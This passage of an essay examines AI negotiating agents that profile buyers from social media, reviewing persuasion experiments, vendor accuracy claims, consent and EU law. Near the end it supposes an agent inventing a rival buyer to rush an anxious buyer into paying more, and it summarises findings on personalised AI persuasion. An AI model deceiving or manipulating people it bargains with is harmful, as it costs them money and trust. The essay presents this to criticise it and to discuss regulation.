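Some tactics work differently on different people, as asking for favours did in Mell and colleagues' ultimatum games. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which expressing anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. This is weak support for personality profiling, because an agent can't tell from the buyer's agreeableness whether he has another bicycle he could buy. Vaccaro and Curhan also describe a theory that warmth invites warmth and dominance invites submission, which would make the best manner depend on the other negotiator.

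More evidence about tailoring comes from advertising and political persuasion. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran Facebook ads for a British beauty retailer that reached about 3.1 million people. They targeted women associated with pages whose fans tended to be very extraverted or very introverted. Women in each group saw ads written either for extraverts or for introverts.

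Women who saw matching ads were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw mismatched ads, with about 15 purchases for every 100,000 people reached compared with 10. Matching made no difference to clicks. In a second experiment, matching ads for a crossword app to people's openness made them 1.31 times as likely to install it, though the effect came mainly from people low in openness.

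Critics of these experiments, including Eckles, Gordon and Johnson in a 2018 reply, pointed out that Facebook tries to show each ad to the people most likely to respond, rather than to people chosen at random. The women who saw matching ads may therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to extraversion. Fans of a page also share more than personality. One of the pages for introverts was about the science fiction series *Stargate*, and its fans may simply prefer a different kind of joke.

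Even if the whole effect is real, it is more useful to an advertiser than to someone selling one bicycle, because five extra purchases per 100,000 people can pay for a campaign that reaches millions. Matz and colleagues also tested only extraversion and openness, so the ads provide no evidence about agreeableness.

Language models make it easy to write a different message for every reader. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than messages without personalization. The experiments had 1,788 participants in total.

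A debate is closer to bargaining than an ad is, because each side can respond to the other. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

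When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people. Without the information, the odds were 22% higher, which was not significant. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the information was only just significant (p = 0.04). Human debaters who had the same information did no better than those without it.

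Participants had supplied these facts in a survey, so GPT-4 did not have to rely on inferences that might be wrong. The facts were also demographic. Political affiliation, for example, is obviously useful in a political debate, but it is less clear how an agent would use it to sell a bicycle.

A much larger later study found less benefit from personalization. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people. Further training and better instructions for the models increased persuasion much more than personalization did.

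If tailoring does work, warning people about it may not protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings about political ads tailored to their personality. The tailored ads kept their persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that tailoring has a small effect on some people, but they don't show that it changes prices. Unlike someone who changes their mind about school uniforms, a buyer who gives in on price loses money, and he can check what similar bicycles cost.

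### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had an agent infer a real person's traits from social media, adapt its tactics to them and then bargain with that person for money. Existing experiments cover parts of this process. Yang and colleagues tested adaptation against simulated opponents, Cosentino and colleagues supplied the information directly, and Matz and colleagues inferred traits from people's real digital footprints but showed them ads.

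A good test would randomly assign buyers to three groups. In the first, the agent would receive the buyer's own profile. In the second, it would receive another buyer's profile without being told of the swap, and in the third it would receive none. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the profile's accuracy matters, since an agent might bargain differently just because it has a profile to read.

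If the profile adds 50 cents to the seller's gain, such a test would need about 12,300 buyers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that the gain varies from sale to sale with a standard deviation of $14, roughly what Barry and Friedman's results imply for the bicycle. A university laboratory would struggle to recruit that many buyers, but a large marketplace could do it.

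### Asking the principal and using a better model

An agent may gain more by learning about the person it represents. In Anthropic's employee market, sellers who wanted an aggressive agent earned more, mainly because they had named asking prices about $26 higher than other sellers when Claude interviewed them. This fits Barry and Friedman's finding about target prices. The bicycle seller's agent can just ask her what price she is aiming for.

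The choice of model also affected prices. Besides the real market, Anthropic ran three simulated copies. In two of these, each participant had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model.

Anthropic compared the 161 items that sold in more than one version of the market. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was selling and $2.45 less when Opus was buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

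The participants barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The items in Anthropic's experiment were mostly cheap and everyone involved worked for the same company, so the dollar amounts may not carry over to other markets. Shah and colleagues found that better models did not bargain better, but they tested only small models. Still, Anthropic measured a clear effect of model strength on the prices of real belongings, and nobody has done the same for a personality profile. A seller could also get a stronger model without learning anything about the buyer.

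### A neutral model that hears both sides

Another approach is to let both parties reveal their needs to a model that represents neither of them. But either party can lose money by being honest. If the bicycle buyer admits that he needs one by Monday, the seller can hold out for a higher price. If the seller admits that she is moving on Friday, the buyer can wait for a lower one. So both keep quiet, although both would like a quick handover.

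In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a way around this that the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985. The parties first reach a deal on their own. A neutral party then interviews each of them in private and proposes a revised deal, which replaces the original only if both accept it. The buyer can mention his deadline more safely at that stage, because the seller can't raise the price without his consent.

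In the experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake. Some pairs kept whatever deal they reached. For the others, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side about its interests and then wrote a new proposal based on the original deal and both interviews.

Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. People who had the interviews rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't. They also considered the agreement fairer. Every proposal added terms other than price, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer, while only about one in eight of the original deals had any.

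Older software for improving finished deals had much less success. In a study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of the 163 pairs that had reached an inefficient agreement on bicycle parts ended up with a better one. That software relied on preferences people had entered before the negotiation, and the two sides had to resume bargaining to use its suggestions. GPT-4.1 instead waited until after the deal to ask people what they wanted, and it wrote the new terms itself.

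People may have been more satisfied for reasons other than better terms. The comparison group had no interview, and people may enjoy being asked what they want. They may also like a deal more when a neutral party presents it as good for both sides. The researchers did not calculate what the new terms were worth, and nobody had to carry them out. People may also have accepted harmless additions, such as a written receipt, that left them no better off.

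In the bicycle sale, a neutral model could arrange a Thursday evening handover with the helmet included, based on the needs that both people had chosen to reveal. It would not help the seller get more than the price she had already agreed to. GPT-4.1 left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and proposed a lower one in the other two.

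## What would consent and privacy require?

The bicycle buyer chose what to post, but he never agreed to let a seller's agent estimate his agreeableness from his posts. Companies have sold such estimates to salespeople for years, and at least two of them now offer them directly to AI agents.

### Personality profiles for sale

Crystal is one of these companies. An agent sends it a person's email address, LinkedIn page, or name and employer, and Crystal's *Personality API* returns a profile of that person and a "selling-to playbook" on how they decide, what wins their trust and what to avoid. The profiles use DISC, which scores people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. DISC is popular in business, but researchers have studied it much less than the Big Five.

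Crystal predicts personality from inputs that include job titles, skills and industries. Working as a nurse, for example, counts towards steadiness, and working as a chief operating officer counts towards dominance. In its *Personality API methodology*, Crystal puts the accuracy of its predictions at about 85%, "self and peer-reported", but cites no study and does not define accuracy. If accuracy means placing people on the correct side of the median, 85% would require a correlation of about 0.89, roughly the same as between two sittings of a good personality test.

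Crystal's other evidence does not test these predictions. Crystal reports that 87.5% of the 8,313 users who rated their own results gave them at least 4 out of 5, but these users had just taken its personality test. In August 2026, it compared its profiles of 100 people with profiles written by four leading AI models. All the systems were given the same scores to work from, so the comparison seems to show which system best writes up a known result.

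Its competitor Humantic AI advertises "pin-point accurate" DISC profiles. In an explanation of its method, the company describes a study of 120 people in which its predictions had an average correlation of 0.71 with observed behaviour, but it does not explain who observed these people or how. It also claims accuracy above 85%, although a correlation of 0.71 would place people on the correct side of the median only about 75% of the time. In the same explanation, the company promises that it uses no social data, but elsewhere it advertises a Twitter handle as a possible input. For its tools that work inside ChatGPT and Claude, Humantic AI reports a 16.2% average increase in revenue from closed deals. It doesn't mention a comparison group, and higher sales wouldn't prove that the profiles were accurate.

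Independent researchers have tested both products. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) used the résumés and LinkedIn profiles of 94 graduate students in New York. They checked whether a student got similar scores from different documents, but did not test whether the scores were accurate. For decisions about individuals, they required a correlation of at least 0.90 between the scores.

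Crystal's scores from students' résumés correlated with its scores from their LinkedIn profiles at 0.23 for dominance and 0.53 for influence, with the other two traits in between. A few students' steadiness scores roughly doubled or halved when the researchers submitted the same résumé as a PDF instead of plain text. For Humantic AI, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30 among the 27 students whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn.

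Such results limit how accurate the scores can be. If both documents are equally informative and lead to unrelated errors, then

correlation between the two scores = (correlation of each score with the actual trait)².

Crystal's dominance scores would therefore correlate with people's actual dominance at about 0.48 (√0.23). At that correlation, the scores would place someone on the correct side of the median 66% of the time. The same calculation gives 76% for influence. Crystal was advertising 80% accuracy at the time. The tests ended in September 2021, so both products may have improved since.

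IBM published more modest figures. Its Personality Insights service inferred the Big Five, along with people's needs and values, from emails, tweets and forum posts. In *25 Tweets to Know You* (2017), IBM researchers Arnoux, Xu and colleagues used data from 1,323 Twitter users to test a method that the company offered to developers. The method's estimates correlated at 0.33 on average with the results of a 50-question personality test, and at 0.29 for agreeableness.

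In an earlier IBM study, *KnowMe and ShareMe* (Gou, Zhou and Yang, 2013), 256 IBM employees took personality tests and let a system analyse their latest 200 tweets. The correlations for single traits were only between 0.05 and 0.2, yet Gou and colleagues reported that the system's results were significantly correlated with the tests "for over 80.8%" of participants. To get this figure, they ranked participants by how well their two sets of scores matched, then added people, starting with the best matches, until the overall correlation was no longer significant. Leaving out the people who fit worst makes almost any correlation look better, so the figure does not mean that the system was right about four people in five.

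IBM stopped accepting new users of Personality Insights on 1 December 2020 and set a date one year later for deleting existing instances, according to *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*, IBM's reference page for programmers. Jones (2020) asked about the decision in *Watson PI Deprecated*, a post on IBM's forum. Sean Sodha replied for the company that the service had been "frozen" for several years, but didn't mention accuracy or privacy. Another customer later recommended Humantic AI in the same discussion.

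Results for a fourth product, Receptiviti, were no more encouraging. In *Predicting Personality from Social Media Text*, Golbeck (2016) compared its scores with those of nearly 9,000 social media users and found average errors of 15% to 30%. Guessing the average for everyone would have produced errors of only about 10% to 15%, if personality scores varied as much in that group as among IBM's Twitter users. Golbeck suggested that comparisons between groups might still be reliable enough for many uses.

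### Consent given by somebody else

When a salesperson buys a profile of someone, only the salesperson has accepted the vendor's terms. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 showed how many people's data can be collected through the consent of a few. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz collect data about their friends too. Facebook later estimated that the data of up to 87 million people, more than 300 for each person who had installed the quiz, had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

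The bicycle seller can let her agent read her own messages, but she can't consent for the buyer. Even the buyer's consent wouldn't cover everything on his page, which contains comments from his sister, photographs of his friends and perhaps a neighbour's news about an operation. If the agent uses these to estimate how wealthy or anxious he is, it also processes information about people who have nothing to do with the sale.

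### Why "the posts were public" doesn't settle it

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is the best-known answer to the argument that anyone may use the buyer's posts because he made them public. Under this theory, information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient may freely tell a doctor about a drinking problem to get help, but it would still be wrong for the doctor to tell the patient's employer. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on what the information is, whom it concerns, who sends and receives it, and on what terms.

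For the bicycle buyer, several of these change at once.

| | The buyer's post | The agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Thanks to a neighbour who fed his cat | He is trusting and dislikes conflict |
| Recipient | Friends, and anyone who visits his page | A seller he is bargaining with |
| Terms | He shares it to thank someone | The agent uses it to decide how much to ask |

The theory can be criticised for favouring old habits, since norms change and in ten years everyone may expect sellers' agents to read their posts. Nissenbaum allows for this by treating a broken norm as a reason for suspicion that a good enough justification can overcome. A new use of information may be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. A profile that helps both people find a better trade could qualify, but one that only shifts a few dollars from the buyer to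 the seller probably couldn't.

The first row of the table matters most, because the buyer never posted that he dislikes conflict. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) separate two steps. A system first extracts facts that a person has stated, then draws conclusions that the person hasn't stated. For instance, a chatbot asked to help write a sick note to a manager may conclude that the user feels under pressure at work. They point out that a request is made in one situation, while an inference about someone's character is supposed to hold in every situation.

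People also struggle to foresee what a model can infer from their words, which weakens the idea that posting amounts to consent. When the buyer thanked his neighbour in a public post, he accepted that strangers might learn about the cat, but he could hardly have agreed to the post being used to set the price of a bicycle two years later.

### The case for looking people up

Still, people have always sized up the other side without asking. A landlord notices an applicant's shoes, and a company's lawyers read interviews with the other company's director. If the bicycle seller paid a cousin who is a good judge of character to spend ten minutes on the buyer's public page, few people would say she had wronged the buyer. The agent does the same reading, perhaps less well. Requiring consent would let the buyer veto what others conclude from things he published himself. Some of these checks also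 protect people, since a seller about to give a stranger her address has good reason to find out who he is.

*Negotiation & Social Media*, by the negotiation advisers at Lax Sebenius, starts from the standards that negotiators followed before the internet. Those standards rule out hacking, bribing insiders, blackmail, fraud and spreading lies, and the bicycle seller's agent does none of these. The paper also compares mining someone's data to searching their rubbish, a weak comparison because people don't publish their rubbish. Its point about trust is more convincing. People who discover that someone has compiled a dossier on them are often dismayed, even if compiling it was legal, and may then stop sharing the information that both sides need to find a good trade.

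The cousin and the agent differ most in scale. The human experts in Chen and colleagues' experiment spent 18 minutes on each person, which at $50 an hour would cost $15, a quarter of the $60 at stake in the bicycle sale. Hardly anyone would pay that to sell a used bicycle, so the cost has protected ordinary buyers without a rule. An agent can compile a profile for less than $3. Its mistakes can also spread further than the cousin's, which may lose the buyer one bicycle. If a company sells the same wrong profile to every seller, the buyer can't escape it by shopping elsewhere.

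The cousin wouldn't announce himself either, so secrecy alone doesn't distinguish them. Negotiators also keep legitimate secrets, such as the lowest price they would accept. But the seller's $320 limit is a fact about her, while the profile contains claims about the buyer, who can't dispute them if he doesn't know they exist. Someone asking about a used bicycle also doesn't expect to be researched, whereas both sides in a company takeover do and can prepare for it.

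Unequal access is a weaker objection, because people already accept that some negotiators can afford better lawyers. Giving the buyer a profiling agent too would restore equality, but both people would lose privacy. They might also lose money. If each agent spends $3 on a profile and uses it to take $1 from the other side, the gains cancel out and each person ends up $3 poorer.

The comparison with the cousin therefore fails mainly because profiling takes so little effort that it can happen to everyone, without their knowledge, even over trivial sums. It seems reasonable to let an agent check that a buyer is a real person without asking him, but to require his consent before it estimates his temperament to bargain against him. This distinction depends on the agent's purpose, which outsiders can't always see, so a marketplace could enforce it more easily by limiting what agents on its site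 may collect.

### What people say about being profiled

Gou and colleagues asked participants whether they would share the traits that IBM's system had derived from their tweets, and 61.5% were willing to share them at work if the system protected their privacy. They were more willing to share with close colleagues and managers than with distant colleagues or the public. The other 38.5% were unwilling, even though they had volunteered for the study. IBM had identified 1,325 employees with enough tweets, and the more than 1,000 who did not complete the study may have been more private.

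Participants preferred to share flattering traits. They were happier to reveal high agreeableness than low agreeableness, and they were least willing to share neuroticism, especially if they scored high. A reputation for being agreeable helps in an office but is, if anything, a slight disadvantage when haggling over a single price, so a person might gladly show a manager the same score they would hide from a seller.

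Some also wanted to know who was looking at their profile, to exclude particular tweets, or to stop sharing during difficult periods. One wrote that a work account shows only a "brand" image, which is also a reason to doubt the system's estimates.

To study reactions to language models, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories and showed each one next to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users in the United States rated 215 inferences. On average they were more curious than upset, and their comfort averaged 3.97 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

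Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 4.82 for the 82 that scored lowest on both. One woman did not deny that she might be socially isolated, as the tool had suggested, but she was shocked that it could infer that from what she had written.

Comfort also depended on who would use an inference, and for what.

| Who would use the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
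|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve later conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to take actions for the user | 2.34 |

Participants said they had chosen to deal with the AI company and got something in return. Several said they would tolerate some discomfort if an inference was useful to them. The bicycle buyer has made no such choice, and the seller's profile of him is not meant to help him.

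Neither study covered tools used by an opponent. IBM's participants imagined sharing their traits with colleagues, and even the third-party tools in the 2026 study were supposed to act on the user's behalf. The closest comparison is with advertisers, who some participants feared would exploit their health problems or insecurities. People would probably be even less comfortable with an opponent in a negotiation, but there seems to be no study of this. The 2026 averages are also rough, because the study had only 18 participants, most of them very familiar with AI.

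### When the profile is correct

A profile isn't acceptable just because it is accurate, since some harms happen only when it is right. People are likely to lose little money directly, because personality predicts prices only weakly. An agent could do more damage by choosing whom to pressure. If it correctly identifies an anxious buyer, it might claim that someone else is coming for the bicycle at five o'clock. The buyer might then pay too much, or spend the afternoon worrying and give up.

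Other harms have little to do with the price. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, 15 of the 215 inferences were accurate but made people uncomfortable. These inferences tended to concern emotional struggles, details of identity that could expose someone to discrimination, or confidential work. One participant called an inference about legal records and gender identity "a little bit of a violation". A seller's agent that collects such information may keep it long after the bicycle is sold, or mention it to a seller who knows the buyer's family.

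If people come to expect that negotiators will infer their traits from social media, they may change what they post. A buyer might stop thanking his neighbours in public because gratitude makes him look like an easy target. His friends would then miss posts he would otherwise have shared, though they had no part in the sale.

### When the profile is wrong

At the accuracy GPT-4 achieved on Facebook posts, it would put about 40 buyers in 100 on the wrong side of the median for agreeableness. An agent that wrongly rates the buyer as hostile might answer him curtly or sell to someone else, and he would never find out why. The seller may also lose if the buyer she avoided would have paid more. Such errors can also harm some groups more than others.

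Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered inaccurate. In one case, the tool attributed a detail from a job advertisement to the person who had pasted it into the chat. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request.

Commercial profiles can attach such errors to the wrong person. Rhea and colleagues found that when Humantic AI processed a document containing an email address and a LinkedIn link, it permanently connected the two. After one student listed a reference's contact details on a résumé, the system connected the reference's email address to the student's LinkedIn profile. It also connected a pop star's Twitter account to a software engineer with the same name.

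People need a way to correct profiles that are wrong and a way to stop others from using profiles that are right. "Correcting" an accurate profile would only make it more revealing. Crystal lets a person verify or correct a predicted profile by taking its own personality test, after which the company puts the accuracy at about 95%. If the bicycle buyer objects to a stranger's guess about his personality, he has to answer a questionnaire that will give later sellers a more accurate profile.

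### What valid consent would look like

If the marketplace where the bicycle is for sale wants to allow profiling only with real consent, it would have to ask the buyer before the agent opens his account, because he can't take the information back afterwards. The notice should be short and specific: "This seller uses an AI agent. May it read your own public posts to suggest a pickup time and extras? Your answer will not affect the price." A sentence in the general terms would not be enough, since few buyers would read it or connect it with a used bicycle. The permission would cover the buyer's own posts but not his sister's comments.

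A buyer who writes to ten sellers would soon click through such notices without reading them. Monteiro and colleagues warn that asking for permission at every step can become an unreasonable burden. The marketplace could instead apply one answer to all sales, with profiling off until the buyer turns it on.

Refusing to be profiled must not lead to a worse price, which is hard to guarantee. Suppose some buyers would pay at most $340, some $360 and some $380, and a profile reveals each buyer's limit. If agents give better prices to buyers with lower limits, the $340 buyers will agree to profiling. Agents can then infer that anyone who refuses would pay at least $360, and raise the price for them. Now the $360 buyers are better off agreeing too. Only the $380 buyers still refuse, so agents can infer their limit from the refusal. Economists call this unravelling. It would be slower and less complete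 with profiles as inaccurate as today's, but it could still put pressure on people to agree.

The marketplace can limit this by not telling agents who refused. An agent would see "no profile available" for buyers who refused, buyers who have no social media accounts, and a random share of those who agreed. A $10 discount for agreeing would undo this protection, because people who refused would pay $10 more than people who agreed. The simplest rule is that profiles must not affect the price. The agent could still use a profile to offer the helmet or suggest a convenient day. The seller would lose very little, since estimated agreeableness barely predicts the price.

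Even these rules work only where people can walk away from the deal. The buyer can look for another bicycle, but a tenant applying for the only flat she can afford may agree to profiling because she needs the flat. In such cases, banning personality profiling would be safer than asking for consent.

A buyer who agrees to be profiled should see the agent's conclusions, and the posts behind each one, before bargaining starts. Participants in the 2026 study used this kind of evidence to decide what to correct and what to restrict. He should also be able to delete a conclusion without giving a reason or taking a test. He might delete something true or add something false, but if profiles can't affect the price, he has little reason to lie, because pretending to want the helmet would only get him an item he doesn't want.

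When the sale ends or the talks fail, the marketplace should delete the profile, along with any copies held by outside companies. Offering a delete button doesn't guarantee that the data is deleted. When Rhea and colleagues tested Humantic AI's opt-out form, the old scores stayed in place, and a new account could still retrieve results for the same people. The system also produced new profiles from LinkedIn pages that their owners had deactivated. Humantic AI still offers an opt-out, which may work better now. A marketplace can repeat the researchers' check by submitting a deleted buyer's details from a new account and seeing whether a profile comes back.

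The marketplace would still need some records to check that its rules work. Chawla and colleagues recommended that developers of agents that adapt to personality and demographics be open about what the agents can do and regularly monitor them for discriminatory behaviour. For these checks, the marketplace could keep the final price and a note of whether the agent had a profile, but not the posts or the trait estimates. To compare groups, it could ask some buyers to volunteer their gender and ethnicity for that purpose only.

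The random share of consenting buyers whose profiles the marketplace withholds can serve as a comparison group. If the other consenting buyers pay more on average, their profiles are affecting prices despite the promise in the notice. If prices vary with a standard deviation of $14, the marketplace would need about 3,100 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a $1 difference. To check whether refusing costs money, it could send pairs of test buyers with the same script to the same agents, as Ayres and Siegelman did with car dealers, and have one buyer in each pair refuse profiling. If those who refuse get worse offers, the agents have found a way to recognise them, and the marketplace should turn profiling off until it finds out how.

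## What does the law allow?

The bicycle sale could be unlawful in one country and legal in another. In the European Union, data protection law covers almost any use of information about a person, even information that person has published. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an agent there is subject to state privacy laws, new state rules on personalized prices and a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In both places, a company that runs an agent has more legal duties than a woman selling one bicycle.

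### Is a guess about someone personal data?

Suppose the seller and the buyer live in Berlin, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. That includes guesses such as "He is trusting and dislikes conflict." In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments are personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. The buyer's profile meets this test because it is about him and the agent uses it to decide what to charge him.

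In a narrower, earlier ruling, *YS* (2014), the Court held that a legal analysis in an immigrant's file was not itself personal data, although the facts it contained about him were. A trait estimate is closer to the examiner's comments in *Nowak*, because it describes a person rather than interpreting a law.

Estimating agreeableness from posts is also profiling. Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour, reliability or economic situation. The GDPR doesn't ban profiling in general, but whoever does it needs a legal basis and has to respect the buyer's rights.

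### Does a private seller have to comply?

The GDPR exempts people who process data for a "purely personal or household activity". The seller could argue that this covers her because she is selling her own bicycle, she publishes nothing about the buyer, and many people look up strangers before meeting them.

The Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly, though. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court refused to apply it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath. In 2018, the Court also refused to apply it to Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who, while preaching door to door, had noted down people's names, beliefs and family circumstances without telling them, as a memory aid for later visits. It held that this activity reached beyond the preachers' private sphere.

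The bicycle profile resembles those notes, since it describes a stranger who doesn't know about it, and the seller uses it in dealing with him. But the preachers belonged to an organized community that coordinated their visits, while the seller acts alone and probably only once. She has a reasonable case, though it could fail. Someone who sells twenty bicycles a month for profit has almost no case.

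The exemption would not protect the company behind the agent. Under the GDPR's introductory recitals, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for private people's data processing. A company's duties depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to process the data, or a processor, which follows a customer's instructions. In the bicycle sale, the seller never asked for a personality profile. The agent looked the buyer up because somebody had designed it to, so it would be hard for the company to claim that it was only following the seller's instructions.

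### Finding a legal basis

A company that counts as a controller must have one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Three could plausibly apply here.

Consent has to be informed, specific and freely given. The buyer knows nothing about the profile, so he can't have consented to it.

A controller may also process data that it needs for a contract, or for steps that the person requested before entering one. But the buyer asked about a bicycle, which the seller can sell him without knowing his personality. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, and doubted that personalized content on a social network met this test.

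The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, which has three conditions. The controller must have a lawful interest, the processing must be strictly necessary for it, and the person's interests must not override it. In October 2024, the Court ruled on a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. It accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, so wanting a better price for a bicycle could qualify. But it noted that the association could have asked its members first.

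The profile would probably fail the second condition. The agent can find a sensible price by checking what similar bicycles cost, and the evidence on bargaining suggests that estimated agreeableness is worth only cents per sale. To defend the profile as necessary, a company would have to claim that it works better than the research indicates. The third condition is no easier to meet, because the balancing test considers people's reasonable expectations, and few people expect their thank-you notes to affect the price of a bicycle.

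Checking whether the buyer is a real person would be much easier to defend. The GDPR's recitals list fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and the agent could do this without reading years of posts.

### Telling the buyer, and letting him refuse

Article 14 applies when a controller gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned. The controller must tell him what kinds of data it has, where they came from, why it is using them and on what legal basis. It normally has up to a month, but if it uses the data to communicate with him, it must tell him this by the first message. The agent would therefore have to mention the profile no later than its $375 counteroffer.

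A company doesn't have to give notice if doing so would take disproportionate effort. An agent that is already writing to the buyer can't rely on that exception. A company might instead claim the exception for notices that would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, since a buyer who knows about the profile may bargain differently. But European data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines on transparency that this exception applies only if the processing is fair and has a valid legal basis.

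If the company relies on legitimate interests, the buyer can object under Article 21. The company must then stop processing his data unless it has compelling grounds that override his interests, and getting a slightly better price for a bicycle is unlikely to qualify. The company must also tell him about this right no later than in its first message to him.

### When a guess reveals something sensitive

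Article 9 gives extra protection to data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters. It forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

In Case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether the GDPR's protection of sensitive data covers facts that are inferred rather than stated. Lithuania required certain officials to publish declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive by itself, but readers can often deduce an official's sexual orientation from the partner's name. The Court held that the protection covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly.

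The deduction doesn't have to be certain either. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even though the customer might be buying it for someone else. Estimates of emotional stability in a personality profile partly reflect a tendency to depression, though low stability isn't itself an illness. If the agent records that the buyer is probably depressed, it has most likely created health data, even if the buyer isn't depressed.

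An exception covers information that a person has "manifestly made public", so the agent might be allowed to read a public post in which the buyer mentions his church. It doesn't cover everything that can be guessed from other posts. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had spoken about his sexual orientation at a public event. In 2024, the Court ruled that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation for advertising.

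In the 2023 Meta case, the Court held that the ban can apply to an entire dataset if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them. The ban could therefore also cover a whole account that an agent downloads without separating the data, because years of posts will nearly always mention an illness, a vote or a religious holiday.

### Is a price an automated decision?

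Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The bicycle agent acts without human review, so it easily meets the first condition. It is doubtful that its price affects the buyer significantly enough to meet the second, because the buyer can refuse $375 and look elsewhere. The authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions mention personalized prices, but their example is a price so high that it effectively shuts someone out. An agent that turned down a tenant because of a personality estimate would be much more likely to fall under Article 22.

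The *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 could affect companies such as Crystal that sell profiles and leave the negotiating to others. The Court held that calculating a person's score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German credit agency in the case had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. If a landlord's agent rejected everyone below some agreeableness score, the company that sold the scores might therefore be making automated decisions about people it had never dealt with.

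People can also demand an explanation of such decisions. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how her data had been used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

Since May 2022, another EU law, the Consumer Rights Directive, has required traders selling at a distance to tell consumers if they personalized a price by automated decision-making. The rule has no exception for haggling, but it covers only traders, so it would apply to an online bicycle shop but not to the bicycle seller. The shop wouldn't have to say which data it used.

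### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. One ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Another covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

Both bans require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. If the agent invented a rival buyer to rush an anxious man into paying $25 more, it would be deceiving him, but the loss is probably too small for the first ban. The second ban also covers only listed vulnerabilities, and being anxious or trusting isn't one of them unless it amounts to a disability. Ordinary consumer or contract law might still apply to the lie.

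The ban on social scoring, which does not require significant harm, may fit the bicycle profile better. It covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted" personality characteristics. The ban applies when the resulting score leads to detrimental treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose. In the bicycle example, the agent read years of the buyer's posts to friends, predicted the buyer's personality and charged more for the bicycle.

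It is still uncertain whether a court would call one private estimate a social score. The Act's recitals describe scores that exclude people or discriminate against them, and allow lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose. Legislators may not have had an extra $25 in mind. But a company that sold the same personality score to thousands of sellers would be closer to social scoring, and it could hardly call the evaluation lawful without a legal basis under the GDPR.

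Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that chats with buyers on a marketplace would have to tell them it is AI, but not that it has read their posts.

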